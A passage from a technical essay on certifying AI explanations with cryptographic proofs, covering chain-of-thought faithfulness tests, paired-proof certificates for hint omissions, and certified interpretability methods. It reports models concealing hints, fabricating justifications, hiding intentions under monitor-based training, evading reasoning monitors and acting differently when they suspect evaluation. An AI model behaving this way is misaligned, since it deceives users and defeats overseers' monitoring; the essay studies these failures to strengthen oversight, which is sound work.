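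Five assumptions of the fourth kind remain, and for each, Koomullil specifies what evidence a company should keep, which inputs that evidence covers and how often to retest it. This is more useful to an auditor than a certificate that reports a successful type check without disclosing the model's judgment behind it. A bank using the framework would have to disclose, for example, that a language model had translated "your debts were too high" into a formula.

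An auditor can check these certificates without the model's weights, prompts or random choices, which makes them easy to verify but also means they cannot establish how the model reached its output. Koomullil mentions the danger that a conclusion rests on a written step the model never used. Only one of the five assumptions concerns reasoning steps, and it covers how likely a step is to be correct, not whether the model used it.

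## Whether written reasoning produced the answer

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on loans. The model reads an application, writes a page of reasoning about income and debts, and ends with "refuse". The bank attaches a proof of inference for the whole transcript. Let p be the prompt (the application and the bank's instructions), r_1 to r_n the tokens of the reasoning, and y the decision. If the model always writes its top choice as the next token, the proof shows that the bank knows weights W that open its commitment and satisfy

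r_i = top(F(W, p, r_1, …, r_(i−1))) for every i, and

y = top(F(W, p, r_1, …, r_n)).

The applicant now knows that the committed model wrote every word of the reasoning and had all of it in its context when it computed the decision. But both equations could hold even if the decision depended only on the district on her form and would have been the same after any other reasoning.

The bank could try to show that the written reasoning affected the decision by running the model on an edited version and proving that the decision changes. This takes only one more forward pass, but it proves little because the model may just copy the last line of the reasoning. If that line is "so the bank should refuse", changing "refuse" to "approve" would flip the decision without showing why the model wrote "refuse". Many researchers therefore change the prompt instead, let the model write new reasoning, and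 check whether it mentions the change.

### Experiments with planted hints

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* builds on two papers from 2023, which *Lie to Me* summarises. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these features swayed models' answers even though the models never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

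Anthropic's researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often made up false justifications instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

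*Lie to Me* repeats the hint experiment on twelve models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, according to a language model used as a judge. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and the number of parameters a model used per token explained very little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the earlier study, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit.

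Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?"

Training can make the problem worse. Developers can have a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and reward the model when the monitor finds no sign of cheating. A little of this training can improve the model's behaviour, but too much can teach it to write reasoning that hides its intentions while it still cheats at a significant rate. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then overestimate the improvement.

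These experiments infer unfaithfulness from behaviour. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) instead compare the text with the network's internal states. They translate each layer's activations into the words those activations make the model more likely to write, so they can track the internal states and the text on the same scale. The two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. In unfaithful reasoning, words connected with the question's context faded early from the internal states, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them.

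The classifier built on such differences beat the best alternative by more than nine percentage points on each of two models. A language model that judged only the written text averaged 57.5% on one of those two models, where guessing would score 50%. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is faithful, at least on these datasets.

### When the text has to carry the computation

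On hard enough problems, the answer must depend partly on the reasoning text. In a standard transformer, activations move only upward from layer to layer, even when attention carries them to a later token. In a model with 64 layers, an intermediate result can pass through at most 64 layers before the model has to write something down and start again from the first layer. If a calculation needs far more steps than this, each depending on the last, and has no shortcut, the model cannot finish it without writing.

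Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems whose chain of steps grows with the input, such as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. The result rests on standard assumptions about computational complexity. They also describe parts of trained networks that read the latest written result and use it for the next step, for example by reading "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

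Experiments on large models partly support this view. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could read the answer long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the models at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, stopping early saved at most 30%, and the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Backtracking and expressions of insight appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change.

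A provider could certify that most of the written reasoning was unnecessary for the answer to a single question. It would prove which answer the model gives after the full reasoning, then prove that the same model gives the same answer after only the first fifth of the text.

Models also seem less able to do hard tasks when they keep their reasoning out of the text. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks while evading it. OpenAI has not seen its GPT-6 Astra models hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

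This should reassure the loan applicant only a little. Subtracting debts from income and comparing the result with a threshold takes only a few steps, so a network can easily do it in a single forward pass. Even when the model relies on its written text for a long calculation, a hint may have influenced which calculation it chose.

Models can also do more and more without writing out their reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this as one reason why the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Inc. Russia reports a similar finding from an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token. This lets a model take more steps without writing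 anything, though Pachocki said that the growing difficulty of monitoring did not depend on such changes.

A proof of inference helps a little here. In systems such as FlashProve, the architecture is public, so a verifier can count the layers and any repetitions. This count sets an upper limit on how many layers a result can pass through between one written token and the next. A system that hid the architecture would have to prove this limit separately.

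### Certifying an omission with two proofs

Existing proof systems can in principle certify a hint experiment on a secret model. The certificate has four parts:

1. A proof that the committed model, given the prompt with the hint, writes reasoning r and answer y.
2. A proof under the same commitment that the model, given the prompt without the hint, answers y′.
3. A check that y is the answer the hint suggested and that y′ is different.
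4. A check that r never mentions the hint.

The verifier runs the ordinary check on each proof and confirms that both refer to the same commitment. The rest needs no cryptography, and anyone can do it by reading the text. In the loan case, the hint would be the applicant's district. The first proof would cover the refusal and its reasoning about debts, and the second would show that the model approves the same application when the district is changed.

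Researchers can already run such experiments through a provider's ordinary service, but they have to trust the provider to use the same model both times, and the public has to trust the researchers not to have invented the replies. Two proofs, one for each run, remove the need for either kind of trust. They also let a sceptic check the result years later without access to the model.

At FlashProve's speed, a pair of runs would take about 18 seconds of GPU time to prove and 34 seconds to check. Proving all 41,832 runs in *Lie to Me* would take about 105 hours on one GPU. But most of the runs would not fit, because FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens and the median length of their reasoning was between 827 and 3,818 tokens, depending on the model.

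The test also works much better if the model chooses tokens deterministically. Suppose a model picks tokens at random and answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, whatever the hint says. Two runs will then differ 48% of the time by chance. A tester could compare many runs with and without the hint, but that multiplies the number of proofs.

Random choices also give the provider ways to cheat. Song does not try to stop a provider from changing its own contribution to the random numbers until it gets a convenient reply. With the default settings, just under half of the generated tokens can break the committed rule for choosing them and the proof will still pass, so a provider could replace the one sentence in a long text that mentions the hint. The first version of the system also does not cover sampling settings chosen by the user, so a tester could not ask for deterministic replies.

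FlashProve's integer arithmetic avoids the randomness, but its test for whole replies does not require every token to be the model's top choice. A paired test should require this, or the provider could again edit the text. The provider would then have to generate the replies with the integer version, because ordinary floating-point replies rarely match it all the way through.

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, so even with exact decoding, one changed answer does not prove that the meaning of the hint mattered. A third proof can serve as a control, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the hint. Testers can also change which option the hint suggests. If a question has three wrong options and the model's answer matches the hint for each of them, luck is an unlikely explanation, because accidental changes that landed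 on the three options equally often would match all three hints only once in 27 attempts.

### One omission and all possible omissions

A single pair, with suitable controls, is strong evidence that the reasoning left out something that affected the answer. This holds even if the tester tried 10,000 prompts and published the only one that worked, though her result would not show that such omissions are common.

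Faithfulness is much harder to certify, because it requires that

for every relevant change to the prompt, if the change alters the answer, then the reasoning mentions what was changed.

No one can test every relevant change to a prompt written in ordinary language, because it has no fixed list of features. Testing possible influences one at a time is also not enough. Suppose a prompt contains an expert's opinion and a leaked answer key, both pointing to B. Either alone would lead the model to answer B, and its written reasoning mentions neither. Removing just one leaves the answer at B, so testing each separately detects neither influence.

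Random tests can at least put an upper bound on how often omissions happen. The earlier rule, that 300 passes rule out failure rates of about 1% or more at 95% confidence, applies here if a regulator draws the tests from a fixed set. But a test counts only if the hint changes the answer. For the least suggestible model in *Lie to Me*, hints changed the answer in 20.2% of runs, so collecting 300 cases would take about 1,500 pairs, or seven and a half hours of proving at FlashProve's speed. Even the model with the best record in that study failed to acknowledge about one hint in ten, so it would have practically no chance of passing all 300.

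The result would depend heavily on who chose the hints. According to the same judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. A provider that chose its own tests could use mostly hints of the first kind. It could also train its model to mention every kind of hint on a published list, so the regulator should reveal the tests only after the provider has committed to the weights.

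The tests should also look like ordinary requests, because a model that recognises a test may report what influenced its answers more carefully than it does for customers. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of the company's coding tool.

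A model could also pass by mentioning everything. If every loan decision began with "I have considered income, debts, age and district", no pair could show an omission. Testers would also need to check for the opposite error, by changing something the reasoning presents as decisive and seeing whether the decision changes.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that an expert favours B might lead a model to look for arguments for B, find a good one, write it down and answer B because of it. According to Exame, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. Zaman and Srivastava's objection is reasonable, but it matters less in the loan case. If an applicant's district prompted the model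 to look for reasons to refuse her, she would want to know, even if the reasons were real.

### Judging whether the text mentions the hint

The last check in the paired test can decide the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for typical phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also checked the cases where the search found nothing, the figure rose to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and accepted 69.7%.

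The table compares the search and panel with the separate judge. The last column, calculated from Young's counts, gives the share of cases in which neither found an acknowledgment.

| Source of the hint | Cases | Search and panel | Separate judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 2.7% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 23.4% |
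| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 20.2% |
| The automatic grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 11.2% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 7.3% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 10.4% |

The methods' results differ most for experts' opinions. Models nearly always mentioned the expert somewhere, but the separate judge often decided that the reasoning did not present the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method can also change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve by one method and seventh by the other.

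For a certificate that the reasoning omits an influence, the safest rule is to count only cases in which every method finds no mention of it. This would leave about one case in ten, which is still plenty, and the provider could hardly object to the verdict. A certificate that the reasoning acknowledges an influence should use the strict standard, since an applicant could not learn from a passing reference to her district that it decided the outcome.

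Anyone can repeat a phrase search and get the same result. Language models understand paraphrases, but the text they read can mislead them. In a UK AI Security Institute simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 51% when it also received the full written reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the monitor got worse. Proving that the monitor ran correctly would not help with this problem.

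### Reasoning that the user never sees

We have assumed so far that the applicant can read the reasoning, but many providers hide it. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's service returns only the final output by default and offers summaries of the reasoning as an option. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure to train it into a more presentable form, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. The first reason is serious because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions.

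Users learn much less when the reasoning is hidden. In *Lie to Me*, a simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and exactly zero. A paired test on the final answer could therefore catch an omission even though the model had discussed the hint in its hidden reasoning. The omission would mislead the user whether or not the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint, but the certificate must specify which text it covers.

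A proof can cover text that stays secret. In Song's design, the hidden reasoning is part of the witness, along with the weights. The proof shows that the provider has a hidden text of the stated length and that, within the system's tolerances, the committed model wrote this text and the text led to the visible reply. This would let a customer check that she received the reasoning she paid for. It would not stop the model itself from cutting its reasoning short.

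The provider could also prove something about the content of the hidden reasoning. Song's system already searches text for listed phrases inside the proof, to check where a reply should stop. A similar search could probably show whether the word "district" appears in the hidden reasoning. To catch paraphrases, the provider could commit to a second model as a judge, run it on the hidden text and prove its verdict. Each such proof reveals a little about the text, so the provider would want to limit how many it gives. It could also publish a commitment to the hidden text with every reply, and open it only if a court or supervisory authority asked. The commitment would prevent the provider from substituting a different text later.

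A summary needs a certificate of its own. If a second model writes the summary, the proof for the first model says nothing about it. Song leaves summaries out of the current system but notes that a separate model commitment could cover them. Let d be a commitment to the hidden reasoning r, V the weights of the summarising model G, and s the summary. The second proof would have to show that

Commit(r, z) = d and s = G(V, r),

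where V matches the published commitment for that model. The proof for the original reply must refer to the same d. Otherwise the provider could summarise some other text.

Even then, the certificate shows only that the summarising model produced s with r as input. The summary might have left out the most important sentence in r. If the hidden reasoning acknowledged 87.5% of influences, and the summaries kept 80% of those acknowledgments, users would learn about only 70% of the influences.

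The paired test still works for summaries if the tester treats the two models as a single system. The tester changes the applicant's district and asks for proofs of both decisions and of the summary that accompanied the refusal. If the decision changes and the summary doesn't mention the district, the provider gave the applicant an incomplete account. Finding out which model omitted the district would require a further proof about the hidden text, or an auditor who can read it.

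## Certificates for mechanisms extracted from a network

A paired test can show that a model left something out of its reasoning, but not what the network did instead. Finding that out requires someone to examine the network's internals and describe a mechanism. The description may identify a circuit, the part of the network that supposedly does the job, or propose a replacement, a simpler calculation that can stand in for a part such as a layer. A certificate for either would prove a limit on how far it departs from the original network.

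Any such limit depends on the inputs it covers. The bank's network from earlier subtracts debts from income and takes off another 10 for applicants from certain districts. Suppose the bank offers "income minus debts" as a replacement. The two scores differ by 10 for applicants from those districts and match for everyone else. If the bank left those districts out of its tests, it could truthfully report an error of 0.

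### BlockCert

Each layer, or block, of a transformer contains attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's row of numbers separately. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) records each block's inputs and outputs while a model reads a set of prompts. It then builds a substitute for the block and measures how closely the substitute reproduces the recorded outputs. The substitute consists of tables of numbers and a short program that applies them in a fixed order.

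For each token, the error is the length of the difference between the two output rows:

e = ‖substitute's output − original block's output‖.

The certificate gives the largest error, ε, and the average error over all the traced tokens. It also gives three coverage figures:

- Activation coverage is the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01.
- Path coverage is the share of tokens for which all yes-or-no choices match, such as which earlier tokens attention may read.
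- Loss coverage measures the effect on the model's predictions when the substitute takes the block's place. A model's loss on a token is high if it considered that token unlikely. Loss coverage is the share of the total loss that comes from tokens whose loss changes by at most 0.001.

Andric typically certifies a block if activation coverage is at least 94% and loss coverage is at least 90%. Andric doesn't use the largest error in this decision, so a substitute could be far off on one token in twenty and still pass.

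The certificate is a small file containing these figures, the thresholds, a description of the prompts, and a hash of each file of weights and recorded data. A verifier program recomputes the hashes, runs the substitute again, and checks that it gets the same figures. This takes little compute. Extracting five blocks of a 1.1-billion-parameter model took about 30 seconds on a laptop. The hashes show that nobody has changed the files since the certificate was made, but not that the recorded activations came from the model named in the certificate. Anyone can check this for an open model by running it, but the owner of a secret model would need a proof of inference with committed activations.

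### From single blocks to the whole model

A small error in an early block can grow as later blocks process it. Let L_i be a limit on how much block i can amplify a difference, so that two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L_i × d apart. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant. Andric proved in Lean that if each substitute stays within ε_i of its original on every input, and L_i applies to both versions of each block, then the outputs of two models with n blocks differ by at most

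Σ ε_i × L_(i+1) × L_(i+2) × … × L_n, summed over all blocks i.

The bound multiplies each block's error by the amplification of every block after it, then adds the results. For 12 blocks with an error of 0.01 each, the bound is 0.12 if no block amplifies differences, so that every L_i is 1. If each block can double a difference, the last block contributes 0.01, the one before it contributes 0.02, and the first contributes 0.01 × 2^11, or 20.48. The total is then 0.01 × 4,095, or about 41.

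The amplification limits that Andric could calculate for real blocks are far above a factor of two. For five blocks of TinyLlama, an open model with 22 blocks, they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block had the lowest of these limits, the first block's error of 0.002 would alone add more than 10^106 to the bound. Actual amplification seems to be modest. In one experiment, Andric scaled down the output of the MLP in block 15, which changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final activations by up to 42.23. The change grew about tenfold over the six remaining blocks, or about 1.5 times per block.

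The theorem also requires an error limit that holds for every input, but the certificates measure errors only on the traced prompts, so ε_i is unknown for any other prompt. On the traced prompts, anyone with both models can run them and compare the results directly, without the theorem. The theorem is correct, but for now it adds little to the certificates.

### What the substitutes contain

| Model | Test | Result |
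|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | two prompts | average error about 0.0000002, activation coverage almost exactly 100% |
| TinyLlama | all 22 blocks | average activation coverage between 94.5% and 100%, depending on the block |
| Llama-3.2-3B | blocks 0, 5 and 10 | errors of about 0.01, all three blocks certified |

For TinyLlama, Andric used four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and ten harder ones (251 tokens) that included legal text, poetry and code. When substitutes replaced all 22 blocks, the model's perplexity on the harder prompts changed by only 0.00006, from about 253. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

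In every one of these experiments, Andric copied the original weights into the substitute without simplifying anything, so the only errors came from small numerical differences between two programs doing the same calculation. The certificates therefore show that a second program reproduces the model almost exactly on a handful of prompts. The copy is no easier to understand than TinyLlama's original 1.1 billion weights, and Andric acknowledges that finding out what the weights mean still takes interpretive work.

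Copying is a sensible way to test the certificate format because a correct copy should pass. The format could also hold a much simpler substitute, but these experiments don't indicate how large its errors would be.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A better test would give no credit for an explanation that just copies the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by whether it shortens a formal proof about the model. A copy doesn't shorten the proof, so it fails this test.

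Their models are trained to output the largest of k numbers. In the main experiments, k is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

They then worked out how the models do it. Attention favours large numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The model copies whatever it attends to. If the largest numbers in the input are 31 and 30, 31 gets about 77% of the attention, so the model outputs 31.

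Gross and colleagues use this account to prove statements of the form "accuracy is at least b". Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given any model's weights, never returns more than that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on the actual weights. The argument is short, so the proof's length is essentially the amount of computation in the record.

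The longest proof runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so an input with four different numbers behaves like a blend of inputs with at most three. If the model gets those inputs right, it also gets the blend right, which leaves a few hundred thousand cases to check. Even shorter proofs bound separate parts of the model independently, or replace the attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on a number's size.

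| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Run inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention scores as well | 2^21 (2 million) | 31.6% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, whereas causal scrubbing, described earlier, fills those parts with random values. A false explanation can therefore produce only a weak guarantee, never a false one. Among proofs of the same length, those for models whose attention depended almost entirely on a number's size guaranteed higher accuracy. This suggests that more faithful explanations yield stronger guarantees, although even the clearest version of the trend explained less than half of the variation.

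*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A verifier program V takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed bound, and a good explanation gives a tight bound with little computation. The bound can also concern properties other than accuracy. For example, a bank could prove that changing the district would leave the decision unchanged for at least a certain share of applicants. The bank would use the explanation to prove this fact about the model's behaviour, and applicants could rely on the fact without understanding the mechanism.

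### Errors without structure

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and replacing their product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst possible way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

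Simple addition has the same problem. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. BlockCert's bound grows very large for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

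The models that find the largest number have no MLPs, and adding MLPs makes the problem harder. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew what its MLP computed, but could confirm it only by trying every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum of the neurons approximates the area under the curve, which has a known formula.

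With this explanation, the researchers could bound the error without checking every pair. The proved bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70% across the model's four main wave frequencies, while the true errors were only 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the researchers could not efficiently show how much these errors cancel.

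### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the tools for bounding a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They set everything outside the circuit to fixed values and require that, for every input z in the region,

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ.

They prove this by placing a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeding both the same input, and bounding the difference between the outputs. Their search for a circuit, like the earlier search for sufficient features, removes components in turn as long as the agreement stays provable. For comparison, they also run the search with a test on sampled inputs instead of a proof.

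| Images | Components in the circuit (sampled / proved) | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits did not match the network throughout the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. A component is a neuron for the digits and an image filter for the other datasets. All the networks are small because the method depends on verification tools that already work poorly on larger ones.

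A bank could also choose fixed values for the components outside the circuit that make the circuit look faithful. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits that agree with the network for any values the other components could take on inputs in the region. Of the circuits they found by setting the other components to zero, only 38% to 58% met this stricter condition, depending on the dataset.

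The stricter condition also helps keep useless components out of the circuit. Suppose one component computes x2, two others both compute x1, and the network outputs 1 when an odd number of its active components are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. A search that tries removing one component at a time would keep both copies, because removing only one breaks the circuit, even though removing both would be harmless. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to agree with the network for every input and every permitted value of the components outside it, and if the permitted values cover the input region and can be combined freely. Under these conditions, adding components never breaks a circuit, so the search ends with one from which no group of components can be removed. Other circuits may also qualify.

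*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that the circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the examples used to find it. The method deletes each example with a set probability, searches for a circuit using the rest, repeats this 1,000 times, and keeps the components that nearly always appear. With the paper's usual settings for images, the guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping one example. The method works on larger networks than Hadad and colleagues' method can handle, including GPT-2 small, where the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones without losing accuracy.

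But a stable circuit can be unfaithful. On one set of difficult photographs, the full image network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, since the circuits seem to have kept the relevant features and dropped misleading ones. The circuits are poor explanations of the network, though, because they get the right answer where the network got it wrong. An applicant needs an explanation of the decision the bank's network made, including any mistake. The test also favored the circuits, because each was given only pictures of its own category, so one that always output that category would have scored 100%.

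Developers can also train networks whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses language models in which most weights are zero. The researchers spent about a day on each circuit and checked it by setting the rest of the model to average values. One circuit counts brackets by averaging a signal over the text. This suggested that extra text would dilute the signal and make the model fail, which led the researchers to an input that does so. Predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence for an explanation, and a prover could certify the failure with a single forward pass. But small circuits are not always easy to understand, and the researchers call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

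### What learned features leave out

In ordinary language models, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of neurons explains little. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of features, which are meant to have one meaning each. A common type is the sparse autoencoder, which writes a row of activations h as

h = (a few features, each multiplied by its strength) + e,

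where e is the part that the features fail to reproduce. A related network called a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through features, so it can take the MLP's place.

The usual measure of e is the share of the activations' variance that the features explain. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this measure can be misleading. Their sparse autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but a few unusually large activations had placed about 99.9% of it along a single direction. The features missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, which lowered the total explained by only about 0.03 percentage points because so little of the variance lay there.

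The features were also unreliable. In GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start left an average of 47 of the 50 most important features without a match. This again lets a bank choose the most harmless-looking version. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features reappeared in the affected models. For Qwen, this also cut the error outside the dominant direction by about a third.

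*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on e that hold for every activation in a set around a sentence, not only on average. The set includes activations produced by replacing words with synonyms. In the paper's example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens. After a small change in wording, the main features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

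For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left little overlap between the old and new lists of the 20 strongest features. In the worst layer, only 27% of the features on either list appeared on both. Some of this change comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next token after 21% of such replacements.

Ladner and Althoff proved that, in an early layer of GPT-2, no number in e exceeds 1. Rewording a sentence changes the activations by about as much, so this limit is not very reassuring. The proved limits were larger in later layers, and a search for bad inputs found large errors there too, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90% in the layer they tested. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Each limit applies to a single layer,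 and Ladner and Althoff have not yet combined them into a proof for the whole model.

### Stating the remainder openly

A certificate could include e directly instead of only as part of an average. The bank would commit to e along with the activations, then prove that the features and e add up to h. It could also prove the size of e, but the Qwen example shows that a small remainder can contain much of the content.

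Proving how e affects the decision would be more useful. The bank could remove e, run the rest of the network, and prove the new output. If the network now approves the applicant, the features alone do not explain why she was refused, and the bank should tell her so in the certificate. A regulator could also require the bank to replace e with the remainder from the same application with only the district changed. If the decision changes, the district is affecting it through e, which nobody has explained. These tests need only a few extra forward passes.

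*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explicitly accounts for the remainder in a compact proof. A crosscoder is a single set of features for many layers. The proof adds up the errors layer by layer, including those from interactions between features. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives +3 from one feature and −2 from another outputs 1. If each feature acted alone, the outputs would be 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

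In ordinary crosscoders for a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Still, the method gives readers a checkable measure of how much features interact, and it could remove the need to write each compact proof by hand.

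Even a small, disclosed remainder would not show that the features are named correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that a description can predict when a feature is active yet fit unrelated features equally well. It also warns that changing a feature may change the output in a way the unmodified model never uses. Some concepts may also have no feature. Ladner and Althoff point out that a set with too few features might never reveal a dangerous one, though a remainder that stays large despite training is a warning sign.

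### Hiding the weights

None of these certificates is zero-knowledge as published. BlockCert's are the furthest from it, because the substitutes contain the model's own weights. To hide them, the bank would replace the hashes with a hiding commitment, then prove the outputs of the original blocks and the substitutes on the traced prompts, and that no error exceeds ε. This is practical because the traces are short. At zkLLM's speed per parameter and token, proving TinyLlama's run on all 251 tokens would take about eight seconds, ignoring fixed overhead. But proof systems use exact arithmetic, in which a copy has no error, so the effort would be worthwhile only for a simpler substitute, which the bank could publish as its explanation.

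Compact proofs are a more natural fit. With E for the explanation and b for the bound, the relation would be

Commit(W, z) = c and V(W, E) ≥ b.

The program V, the explanation and the bound are public, and only the weights and the random string z are secret. The argument that V never overstates the bound also contains no secrets, so people can check it once and reuse it for every model of that type. A zero-knowledge proof takes longer when it covers more computation, so a good explanation makes it faster. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, the proof based on three different numbers needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, but nobody has useful compact proofs for large models.

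For circuits, the bank could keep the search private and prove only that the final circuit agrees with the network. PANDA proves bounds on a network's output while keeping the weights private, and the bank could apply it to the network and the circuit side by side. But Hadad and colleagues use a stronger verifier that can split a hard problem into many cases, and each case would need its own proof. To show that a component is necessary, the bank could prove that the circuit fails without it on a single input, if it can find such an input.

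The bank might not want to disclose the circuit, since a list of important neurons would reveal something about the network's design. It could keep the list secret and prove that there is a circuit that never reads the applicant's district and agrees with the network to within δ on every application in a region. Changing the district could then change the network's score by at most 2δ. If the components are whole neurons, network A would pass this test with x2 as the district, because one of its neurons computes x1 and the other does nothing. Network B would fail even though its output never depends on x2, because both of its neurons read x2 and so neither could be in the circuit.

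## What a combined certificate would contain and cost

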